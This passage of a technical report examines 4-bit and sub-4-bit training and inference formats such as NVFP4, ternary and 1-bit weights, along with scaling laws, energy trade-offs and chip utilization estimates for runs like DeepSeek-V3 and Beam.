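Nvidia took its main 12-billion-parameter model 3.43 trillion tokens into training and removed parts of the training method one at a time to test whether each was needed. Training got worse without block-consistent scales, the rotation or stochastic rounding. It stayed stable with fewer layers in BF16, so Nvidia was cautious in keeping 16% of layers in BF16 for that run.

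### How closely 4-bit runs track higher precision

The usual yardstick is the relative gap in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Model | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, 2025 recipe | 10 trillion | Separate FP8 run | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
| 30B mixture-of-experts, Mosaic recipe | 1 trillion | Separate BF16 run | Under 0.81% |
| 8B, Mosaic recipe | 1 trillion | Separate BF16 run | Under 1.2% |
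| 550B mixture-of-experts, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | Short BF16 branches | Under 0.4% on average |

The 12B model's gap widened near the end, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate (the size of each correction). Its benchmark scores were close to the FP8 model's, at 62.58% against 62.62% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but its coding average was lower, 56.7 against 59.5, which Nvidia suspects is due to noise in the final checkpoint. The run can't be used to measure how much faster 4-bit training is. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that it simulated 4-bit rounding around ordinary BF16 multiplications, whereas later runs used the chip's real 4-bit circuits.

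*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared the competing recipes on equal terms and combined their best parts into one called Mosaic. Mosaic goes back to finer scales for the weights, rotates the inputs of both backward multiplications, uses the two-scale trick from *Four Over Six*, and replaces stochastic rounding of gradients with a less noisy unbiased method. It narrowed the loss gap by 0.36 percentage points on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token) and by 0.24 points on a conventional 8-billion-parameter model. Three repeated runs differed by at most 0.06%, too little to explain the improvement.

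Better rounding didn't remove the need to exempt some layers from 4-bit training. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8B model diverged after 300 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that better rounding can't fix whatever goes wrong in the layers that need exempting.

Changing the model might help. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) found that a Transformer variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length could do without the rotations and the matrix-wide scale. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) then trained a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens, 15 times as long as the 8B model lasted, without exempting the first or last layers. However, they ran the last quarter of training in BF16, including the whole period of falling learning rate, when loss gaps tend to widen.

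The largest test is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model. Nvidia branched off the 4-bit run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each branch in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model entirely in BF16. The gaps between the branches and the 4-bit run were small, but the branches started from weights produced by 4-bit training, so they are only a proxy for a model trained in BF16 throughout.

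The run diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia had tried to reduce communication by summing some gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits, a change it then reversed. Nvidia never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. A BF16 branch diverged in the same way, so 4-bit arithmetic at that point probably didn't cause it, although the preceding 16 trillion tokens of 4-bit training might have. Nvidia went back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate early, and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

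### Judging a claim of lossless 4-bit training

The length of a training run is the easiest thing to check. A 200-billion-token experiment would have missed the 8B divergence. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. A convincing run should cover at least a trillion tokens and include the final phase, when the learning rate falls.

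The loss gap tends to shrink as models grow. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* it was under 1% with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% with 8 billion. But some failures appear only in large models, so success on a small model is weak evidence of stability on a large one. For example, random sign flips made a clear difference to Nvidia's 12B model but none to its 1.2B model.

The list of exempt layers matters because "4-bit training" rarely means that the whole network is trained in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* kept the final 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other kinds of layer. The Mamba layers (a substitute for attention that takes less compute) needed 8 bits at their outputs because up to 40% of the values there went to zero on a smaller model. Readers can't estimate the saving from the exempt share of layers unless they also know the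 exempt share of arithmetic.

Benchmark scores are the weakest evidence that four-bit training is lossless. Across three repeated runs of the same recipe, the 8B model's MMLU-Pro score varied by 9.8%, too much to rule out a drop of a few percent. However, a small gap in loss may not matter in practice. When Nvidia switched Nemotron 3 Super to 8 bits late in training, the loss improved but the benchmark scores didn't.

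### What the saving comes to

Suppose 15% of the work stays at 16 bits, the rest moves to 4, and cost is proportional to bits. Then:

**relative cost = 0.85 × 4/16 + 0.15 × 16/16 = 0.3625**

The saving over all-16-bit training is about 2.8x (1 ÷ 0.3625) instead of 4x, because the exempt 15% stays at 16 bits and now makes up 41% of the cost. Most developers wouldn't start from 16 bits, though. Compared with an 8-bit run that exempts the same layers, the saving is about 1.6x (0.575 ÷ 0.3625).

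| Case | Saving over all-16-bit training |
|---|---|
| Everything at 4 bits | 4.0x |
| 15% of the work stays at 16 bits | 2.8x |
| Same, counting 4.5 bits per number | 2.6x |
| Same 15%, but 4-bit work runs 6x as fast | 3.4x |
| The 15% runs at 8 bits instead of 16 | 3.5x |
| Measured by Fishman and colleagues | 1.2x |

Computing time isn't really proportional to the number of bits, because it depends on which circuits the chip designer built. Nvidia's GB200 runs 4-bit matrix multiplication 4 times as fast as BF16, and the GB300 runs it 6 times as fast. Both chips run 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. On a GB300, the 1.6x saving over 8-bit training becomes 2.0x.

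The bigger weakness is the assumption that 85% of the work speeds up. Fishman and colleagues measured an end-to-end speedup of about 20% over BF16, even without exempting the first or last layers. If 4-bit multiplication is 4 times as fast, a 20% speedup means that only 22% of the original running time benefited. The rest would be normalization, attention, conversions between formats, communication and other work that doesn't shrink with the number format. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, found the same problem within attention, where the softmax step and delays on the chip dominate the running time once the matrix products are fast.

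The 20% figure comes from one small model. Larger models should do better, because matrix multiplication grows faster with a model's width than the rest of the work. Inference already gains more, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 2.43 times the throughput of BF16 on one interactive workload. Inference has no backward pass, and the smaller numbers also reduce the load on memory. The 7x speedup that Nvidia highlights in *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* covers only matrix multiplication and compares new chips with the previous generation, so it doesn't show how much the format itself saves.

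Closing a loss gap can also take more training tokens. In Nvidia's 2025 tests on an 8B model, MXFP4 ended with a gap of about 2.5% and NVFP4 with 1.5%, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing Mosaic's 1.2% gap on its 8B model would take about 45% more tokens, which would cut the 2.8x saving to 1.9x. This is a crude extrapolation from one comparison, and a developer satisfied with the benchmark scores wouldn't need the extra tokens.

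Forecasts can use 1.2x as the demonstrated saving over BF16 and 2.8x as a reasonable upper figure for current recipes on a GB200. Developers already training in 8 bits could gain at most 1.6x on a GB200, or 2.0x on a GB300. Most of the gap between the low and high figures comes from software and systems problems, so it could close within a few years without a new number format.

### Who trains in 4 bits

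The best-documented user of 4-bit training is Nvidia, which sells the chips. It trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, and in June 2026 it called the latter the largest demonstration it knew of. Thinking Machines Lab has also published work on 4-bit training. In a February 2026 Nvidia blog post, the start-up Radical Numerics is optimistic about low-precision training for scientific models, and Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports "significant latency and throughput gains" from NVFP4 in reinforcement learning. Neither gives numbers, and Nvidia has an interest in publishing favorable accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom disclose the number formats of their training runs, so 4-bit training may be more common than is publicly known.

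Reinforcement learning alternates between rollouts, in which the model writes answers and receives rewards, and training steps, in which it learns from them. Rounding numbers differently in the two phases is a problem because the model being trained then differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers.

In February, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reported that NVFP4 training matched the BF16 baseline, with a mean reward of about 0.95, as long as the rollouts used 8 or 16 bits. With 4-bit rollouts, the reward stopped improving. By July, *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) had both training and rollouts working in 4 bits, using a different block format. It traced most of the damage to the activations during rollouts, where outliers stretched the scale so far that many other values became zero.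 A small correction for the worst rounding errors compensated for this damage.

Also in July, LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) compared BF16 with five low-precision setups on a 30-billion-parameter model. The reward curves nearly overlapped, and rollouts took less time. Its 4-bit recipe covers only the model's experts, the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts design. An earlier LMSYS project, *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026), was also described as 4-bit, but it used 4 bits only for the weights and kept the activations at 16 bits. This saves memory but does little to make the arithmetic more efficient.

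## Estimating what formats below four bits can add

Four bits can be halved only twice more, to two bits and then one, which could add at most another 4x to the 32x that Dally credits to number formats so far. But coarser numbers make a model less accurate, and the developer has to make up the loss with more parameters, which also use energy. A format below four bits helps only if it saves more energy than the extra parameters use.

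### Precision as a multiplier on parameters

Researchers estimate that cost with scaling laws, which are equations that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. They fit the equations to many small training runs. Precision enters as a multiplier on the number of parameters:

**L = A ÷ (N × eff(P))^α + B ÷ D^β + E**

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the bits per number. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The multiplier eff(P) is 1 at 16 bits. If it is 0.5 at a lower precision, a model needs twice as many parameters to reach the same loss on the same data. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) extends the idea to formats that also drop some weights.

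In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) fitted a law of this kind to 465 training runs. They lowered the precision of the weights, the activations and the KV cache separately, and found that each reduction shrinks the effective parameter count by its own factor. When all three have the same precision P, the combined multiplier is roughly (1 − e^(−P/γ))³, where γ is another fitted constant. Assuming that cost is proportional to bits, they estimated that the best training precision is 7 to 8 bits. They also estimated that models below 4 bits would have to be more than four times larger to keep the same loss.

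The fit used models with 30 to 220 million parameters, though Kumar and colleagues checked its predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion. They rounded numbers only in the forward pass, so their estimate leaves out any damage from rounding gradients.

A better training method, *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), soon lowered the optimum. It rotates the weights and activations to spread out extreme values, and ignores the gradients of numbers with large rounding errors. The paper fits a separate multiplier at each precision, using training runs on models of 30 to 800 million parameters. The last two columns of the table follow from those multipliers.

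| Bits for weights and activations | eff(P) | Parameters needed to match 16 bits | Cost relative to 16 bits (parameters × bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.0x | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.0x | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.4x | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.3x | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 6.3x | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 50x | 3.1 |

Four bits is slightly cheaper than three and much cheaper than any higher precision. The cost measure favors low precision because it assumes that training data is plentiful and that only the cost of running the model matters. Even so, two bits costs more than twice as much as four.

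These models are tiny compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which trained mostly in 4 bits and has almost 700 times as many parameters as the largest QuEST model. A better method also lowered the optimum from 7 or 8 bits to 4 within a year, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as a physical limit.

### Trading energy against parameters

A simple example shows how much room there is. Suppose that at 4 bits, multiplication takes 30% of a model's energy and moving data takes 70%. The energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the number of bits, and the energy of moving data falls in proportion to it. Going from 4 bits to 2 then gives:

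**relative energy = 0.3 × (2/4)² + 0.7 × (2/4) = 0.425**

That is a saving of 2.35x. If the 2-bit model needs twice as many parameters to be as accurate, its energy doubles to 0.85 and the saving shrinks to 1.18x.

Twice the parameters is an optimistic assumption. The QuEST multipliers imply 4.4 times as many (0.70 ÷ 0.16), and at that ratio the 2-bit model uses 86% more energy than the 4-bit one. Changing the 30/70 split can't reverse this, because even if multiplication took all the energy, the saving per parameter would be only 4x. Three bits comes closer to breaking even, using 1.44x less energy per parameter but needing 1.6 times the parameters, so the model uses about 13% more energy overall.

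On the same assumptions, going from 8 bits to 4 saves 2.35x and needs only 1.5 times the parameters, for a net gain of 1.6x. So for models that round everything, lowering precision stops helping at about four bits, at least with the methods in QuEST.

### Compressing only the weights

Most of the impressive results below four bits store only the weights in one or two bits and leave the activations at 16. The chip reads the small weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits and multiplies as usual, because GPUs need both inputs to a matrix multiplication in the same precision, as Kumar and colleagues note. This cuts the energy of fetching weights but not the energy of arithmetic. In the efficiency identity, it can raise utilization in decode but doesn't raise peak FLOP per joule.

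Weights tolerate low precision much better than activations do. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, two bits became the best choice, and one bit did about as well as three.

In a larger test, reported in *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three models whose weights each take up 7.8 gigabytes: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine. On the knowledge test MMLU, the 16-bit, 4-bit and 1-bit models scored 33.2%, 50.9% and 51.6%.

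The margin between the two low-bit models is small given that the 1-bit model does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token. It also generated text more slowly for a single user, at 61 tokens a second compared with 79. However, all three models trained on the same 150 billion tokens, only about five per parameter for the largest, so longer training might have widened its lead.

By my calculation from the constants in their scaling law, a 1-bit model needs about 2.3 times as many parameters as a 4-bit model to reach the same quality.

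Counting the scale factors, it stores 3.4 times fewer bits per weight, so the weights take about 1.5 times less memory in total. The same calculation for ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, gives 1.7 times the parameters and 1.3 times less memory.

Whether that saves energy depends on how many users share each fetch. On the A100 figures from Karfakis and colleagues, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 56 picojoules, fetching a 1-bit weight takes 16, and a 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.4. With one user, the larger 1-bit model uses about 41 picojoules for every 57 that the 4-bit model uses. With 32 users, the fetch energy per user is small, and the extra arithmetic makes the 1-bit model use about 40% more energy. The two break even at around ten users. This estimate ignores the KV cache, which each user needs separately. In speed tests by Maskey and colleagues, the advantage of low-bit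 weights also disappeared by a batch size of 256.

### Ternary models

Ternary weights are the most popular format below two bits. A choice among three equally likely values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so people call these models "1.58-bit". The best-known example, BitNet b1.58, has 2 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens.

OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, trained ternary models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips. The model page for *BitCPM-CANN-3B* compares them with full-precision versions on 11 benchmarks. The three larger models kept 95.7% to 97.2% of the full-precision scores, and the smallest kept 90.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model lost more on harder tests, falling from 75.8% to 70.7% on MMLU and from 91.5% to 85.8% on the maths test GSM8K. Training ran about 5% slower than at full precision because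 the chip did the same arithmetic plus the rounding.

Converting a finished model takes less compute than training a ternary one, but it reduces accuracy more. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B*, converted an 8-billion-parameter model, and its average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 72.4% to 64.6%. The converted model kept 89% of the original score, or 78.5% after Malik and colleagues corrected for the many questions a model can get right by guessing. BitCPM's percentages have no such correction, so they probably also overstate how much accuracy the ternary models keep.

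Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model after training does more damage the more tokens per parameter it was trained on. Developers now often train small models on very many tokens, which is a reason to expect conversion to get harder.

The storage savings are also smaller than you would expect from the label. Malik and colleagues' weights use about 1.64 bits each, but the embeddings and other parts stay at higher precision, so the whole file shrank only from 16.9 gigabytes to about 8.8. In a test of one matrix multiplication, their ternary code ran 4.6 times slower than ordinary 16-bit code, mostly because the software is immature.

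The most careful measurement of storage comes from Intel. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the values in 29 ternary models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. The usual packing puts five ternary weights in a byte and takes 1.625 bits per weight in practice, however many zeros there are. Their format uses one bit to mark whether each weight is zero and a second bit, only for the others, to store the sign. If a share z of the weights is zero, the cost is:

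**bits per weight = 1 + (1 − z) = 2 − z**

At 51.5% zeros, the format uses 1.485 bits per weight, or 1.61 with the scale factors. When about half the weights are zero and the signs are evenly split, 2 − z is almost exactly the information content of the weights, so packing the individual values more cleverly could save almost nothing. The format beat the usual packing on 26 of the 29 models. One exception was the largest model, which had 235 billion parameters and only 34% zeros.

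Georganas and colleagues measured decode speedups of up to 1.18x on CPUs and 1.27x on GPUs over the usual ternary packing. They measured no speedup on one client chip with plenty of memory bandwidth per core, because unpacking the weights became the bottleneck.

### Rounding the weights, activations and cache together

To save energy on arithmetic, designers have to use fewer bits for activations as well. Yi, Elgamal and colleagues (2026), in *Few Bits, One Law*, tested this at Meta with 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 2-bit KV cache. Their method rotates each block of numbers and divides it by its overall size, so that weights, activations and cache entries all follow roughly the same bell curve. The same set of rounding levels for each bit width then works across layers and models, and further training adapts the model to the rounding. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks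 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scores 58.5% uncompressed.

| Weights | Activations | KV cache | ParetoQ, an earlier method | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| 2 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 40.5% | 53.6% |

The two methods tie when only the weights are in low precision, so a weight-only test would not have shown the difference between them. With the better method, most of the loss comes from the weights, and the activations and cache add about one point each.

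Scaling up recovered little of the accuracy lost to compression. With everything compressed, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.8%, while the uncompressed models went from 65.1% to 70.1%. Yi and colleagues reused the 3-billion-parameter training settings for the larger model and expect that tuning would help. But if that pattern held, adding parameters would be a very inefficient way to make up for using fewer bits. The researchers measured only quality, not speed or energy.

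### Getting more from the same bits

A better choice of levels can improve accuracy without adding bits. Maskey and colleagues chose the levels for each weight matrix by clustering its values. This gave lower loss than evenly spaced levels at every precision they tested, and the gain was largest at the lowest precision. Evenly spaced formats also waste bit patterns when there are few of them. For example, a symmetric 2-bit format has levels at −1, 0 and 1 and leaves its fourth pattern unused.

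Scale factors also affect the loss. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a 430-million-parameter model with a 4-bit forward pass and found that a finer choice of scales cut the increase in loss from 1.22% to 0.94%. But scales take up space, and their relative overhead grows as the numbers shrink. The half bit per number that NVFP4 uses for scales adds 12.5% at 4 bits and would add 50% at 1 bit. A fair comparison of formats has to count this overhead, which is why *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares its format with NVFP4, which also takes 4.5 bits per value.

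Logarithmic formats store the logarithm of a number instead of the number itself, so a chip can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms, and an adder is much smaller than a multiplier. But the chip must also add up the products, which is hard to do with logarithms, so it has to convert each product back to an ordinary number first.

A 4-bit logarithmic format could use one bit for the sign and three for the size, with each level 1.41 times the one below. Its worst rounding error within its range is 17%, compared with 20% over most of NVFP4's range and 33% between NVFP4's two smallest nonzero levels. The ranges are similar, with the largest size about 11 times the smallest nonzero size in the logarithmic format and 12 times in NVFP4. However, the logarithmic format has no zero, which would be a drawback for models with many zeros.

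The evidence on accuracy is indirect and mixed. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), based on 366 runs, found that exponent bits, which set a number's scale, help slightly more than mantissa bits, which set its exact value. That favors logarithmic formats, which are almost all exponent. But Panferov and colleagues found that evenly spaced 4-bit integers did slightly better than 4-bit floating point, whose levels, like logarithmic ones, are farther apart at larger values. The energy saving is also limited. If multiplication takes 30% of the energy, removing it would improve energy efficiency 1.43x, and a logarithmic format still requires additions and conversions.

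### Why training has a higher floor

Kim and colleagues found a reason training may not go below four bits. Earlier scaling laws treat rounding as a loss of parameters or data, which a developer can make up with a bigger run. The new law adds an error for each pass that a bigger run does not reduce.

They illustrate it with a single weight whose best value is 0.25, in a format that allows only 0 and 1. The training system keeps a precise copy of the weight but measures the error at the rounded value. When the rounded value is 0, the correction pushes the precise copy up until it reaches 0.5 and rounds to 1. At 1, the correction is three times as strong and pushes the precise copy back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and its average error is higher than if it stayed at 0.

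With this law, the best precision rises with the size of the training run. If 4-bit training is 3 times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast, the forward pass should move from 4 bits to 8 at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and both passes should be at 8 bits by about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens already takes about that much compute. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* also found that the best precision rises with compute, and put it between 4 and 8 bits.

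These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data. Kim and colleagues' largest runs used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/250 of the second switching point. Nvidia's larger runs, where the loss gap was smaller in bigger models, suggest that better recipes might shrink the constant error. But coarser formats should increase it, and Agrusa and colleagues already had to keep some layers in higher precision at four bits. The low-bit models in QuEST, *1-Bit Wonder* and BitCPM don't avoid the problem, because they keep high-precision weights during training and save nothing on the backward pass.

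### Where the floor probably lies

These are estimates for current methods, and better methods could lower them.

| Part of the workload | Probable floor | Gain left beyond 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training arithmetic | 4 bits, with some layers higher | None |
| Stored weights | 1.25 to 1.6 bits | About 3x fewer bits per weight, 1.3x to 1.5x after adding parameters |
| Activations | 4 bits | None |
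| KV cache | 2 bits | 2x fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy |

A forecast of peak FLOP per joule should include no gain from formats below four bits. A forecast for decode can include a gain of 1.3x to 1.5x for fetching weights, but only where few users share each fetch. Smaller cache entries help with any number of users, but Yi and colleagues tested their 2-bit cache only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

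Announced hardware is consistent with this. NVIDIA quotes the headline speed of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as 50 petaFLOPS in NVFP4. The ternary models run on chips without ternary multipliers, and Georganas and colleagues' code expands the weights to 8 or 16 bits before using them. Maskey and colleagues note that adding a new format to hardware is expensive and slow, so a chip maker would need to be confident that 2-bit arithmetic works on large models before building it. The largest tests so far have rounded activations to four bits or more.

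## Measuring how much of a chip's peak speed is used

Formats below four bits will add little to peak speed, so more of the remaining gain has to come from using the speed that chips already have. For a training run, the share in use follows from figures that developers often publish:

**utilization = FLOP the model needs ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)**

The FLOP a model needs equals the number of tokens times the FLOP per token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Using more of the chip's peak speed can yield a gain of at most 1 ÷ utilization, or 4x for a run at 25% utilization.

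Papers often call this measure model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which can stay high while a chip is mostly waiting for memory, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026).

### Working out DeepSeek-V3's utilization

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, includes all the inputs needed for this calculation. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

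At 6 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 222 billion FLOP and the whole run takes 3.29 × 10²⁴. The chips worked for 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds in total, so each delivered about 343 trillion FLOP/s. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion and 17% of its 8-bit peak of 1,978 trillion. (The 8-bit peak happens to be almost the same number as the 16-bit peak with sparsity.)

The 6-FLOP rule gives a slightly low count, mostly because it leaves out attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of the hardware, puts the count at about 250 billion FLOPs per token. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the attention matrix is unnecessary, but some software counts all of it and gets about 280 billion.

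| FLOP counted per token | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (no attention term) | 35% | 17% |
| 250 billion (half the attention matrix) | 39% | 19% |
| 280 billion (whole attention matrix) | 44% | 22% |

DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million chip-hours is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by its reported rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion. The total therefore seems to be calculated from a steady training speed rather than taken from a log of the hours the cluster was in use. If so, it leaves out any time lost to crashes, and the 35% describes only the periods when training was going well. The lost time may have been small, since DeepSeek says it never had to roll the run back.

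The choice of peak matters more than either of these corrections because it changes measured utilization by a factor of two. DeepSeek did much of its matrix multiplication in 8 bits, so the 16-bit peak isn't a real limit on the run, and utilization measured against it could in principle exceed 100%. The 17% figure, measured against the 8-bit peak, is better for estimating headroom, and it gives a maximum gain of 5.8x instead of 2.9x.

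Runs that mix number formats need a blended peak. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate it by dividing the total FLOP by the time the work would take if each part ran at its own format's peak. Suppose a GB200 does 85% of its operations in 4 bits, at a peak of 10,000 trillion FLOP/s, and 15% in 16 bits, at a peak of 2,500 trillion. The blended peak is about 6,900 trillion FLOP/s, below the simple weighted average of 8,875 trillion.

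Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia applied this to a training run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. During debugging, they sometimes switched the whole run to 16 bits, and the delivered speed per chip stayed roughly the same. The narrower formats therefore raised the peak and lowered utilization by about the same factor on that run. This is even less encouraging than the 20% speedup that Fishman and colleagues measured, although the run may not have been well tuned during debugging.

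### What training runs report

| Training work | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% (44% with the whole attention matrix) |
| Beam, at steady speed | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam, whole pretraining run | 6,144 GB300s | 13% |
| 608 jobs at an Nvidia research group, 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% on average |
| A recommendation model | 6 A800s | 1.4% |

Reflection's Beam is an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the 21%. The 13% comes from putting the report's totals (23.8 trillion tokens, 6,144 chips and 21.9 days) into the formula. Both numbers describe the same run, but the 13% is the better figure for estimating how much training a cluster completes in a month.

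Beam's chips have 2.3 times the 16-bit peak speed of DeepSeek's, but even at steady speed each delivered only about 1.4 times as many FLOP/s. This is partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and Beam mostly used 16-bit. Still, forecasting from peak speed alone would have missed a large part of the shortfall.

Pedersen and colleagues also reviewed a collection of large Nvidia clusters and found that training utilization averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the work on those clusters had reported utilization figures, and some of those were badly wrong. The figure for one job was 54%, among the highest in the fleet, because the software assumed that the model's experts worked on much wider vectors than they did. The corrected figure was 18%. Published utilization for an unusual architecture is therefore worth checking against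 the formula.

The recommendation model from *EvoSkillRec* (2026) shows how much the achievable gain depends on the workload. Much of the work in such models is looking things up in large tables, and little of it is matrix arithmetic. At 1.4% utilization, the formula allows a 70x gain, but that isn't a realistic forecast because a faster matrix unit couldn't do most of the work.

### Which losses can be recovered

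Failures and restarts are the most clearly recoverable loss. Reflection measured goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that ended up in the final model. Goodput was 77% over Beam's whole pretraining run, which recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median recovery reached its first new step in under 10 minutes but took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed, so a typical restart lost about an hour. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection tuned its alerts, changed how often it saved checkpoints and improved its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%, a 1.26x gain with the same chips and model. Some of the lost time was not caused by failures, because the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work.

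Software can also largely fix uneven load. Chips in a training run work in step, so one slow chip holds up the rest. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips that hold popular experts get more tokens than the others. After each training step, DeepSeek made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underloaded ones slightly more likely. Reflection found that Python's automatic memory clean-up was pausing different chips at different times, so it scheduled the clean-up to run everywhere at once, every 50 steps.

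Time spent waiting for other chips is harder to remove. In DeepSeek-V3's training, chips sat idle for about 10% of each step because of how the model's layers were split among them. Communication also competes with arithmetic for a chip's processing blocks. DeepSeek assigned as many as 20 of the H800's blocks to communication (an H100 has 132). At Reflection, a normalization routine occupied so many blocks that communication stalled, and replacing the routine cut the time per step by 10%.

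Waiting for memory, the main loss in decode, depends mostly on the hardware and the workload.

Mistakes can lower utilization more than one might expect. In one run of a robotics model on 256 H100s, a debugging option left on by mistake made the chips check every exchange of data over a slow connection. Turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. A hardware roadmap would not have predicted this gain, which was possible only because the run was so badly configured.

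Even with all these losses removed, a chip wouldn't reach 100% for long, because power and heat limits slow its clock under heavy load. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only a large 16-bit matrix multiplication on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, 74% of the 1,830 megahertz that its peak speed assumes. A GB200 doing the same kind of work reached about 55% of its peak. If DeepSeek's H800s had the H100's 74% limit in 8-bit work, their maximum gain would drop from 5.8x to 4.3x.

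A forecast for average training work could use an estimated gain of 1.75x to 2.5x, based on raising Nvidia's fleet from 20% of peak speed to the healthy range of 35–50%. The best-tuned runs are already in that range and have less to gain.

### Busy chips and busy fleets

For serving, one utilization figure hides two separate things:

**share of peak delivered = utilization while busy × share of time busy**

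If a fleet's chips reach 20% of peak speed while working but have work only half the time, the fleet delivers 10% of its peak. Keeping it busy all the time would double its output without changing the chips. Better memory or larger batches raise the speed while working, and the share of time spent working depends on demand. Operators rarely publish either number, so estimates like Epoch AI's 10% for inference clusters are guesses about the product of the two.

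Comparing the first factor across types of accelerator is difficult because vendors define utilization differently. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it refers to activity in the processing blocks on Nvidia's chips and to FLOP on Cerebras's. Comparing measured speed with peak speed is safer. The Cerebras CS-3, a single chip made from an entire silicon wafer, has a listed peak 63 times that of an H100. Running an 8-billion-parameter model for few users at once, it took 23% as long per token as the H100, or was 4.4 times as fast. The H100 therefore reached a share of its peak speed about 14 times as large. The test was too small to keep a whole wafer busy, so the gap should narrow on larger workloads.

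The second factor affects energy as well as cost, because idle chips still draw power. Golden and colleagues measured idle power at about 20% of the rated maximum for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, 30% for Intel's first-generation Gaudi, 40% for SambaNova's chips and 80% for the CS-3. The effect on energy per token is:

**energy per token, relative to a fully busy chip = 1 + (idle power ÷ busy power) × (1 − b) ÷ b**

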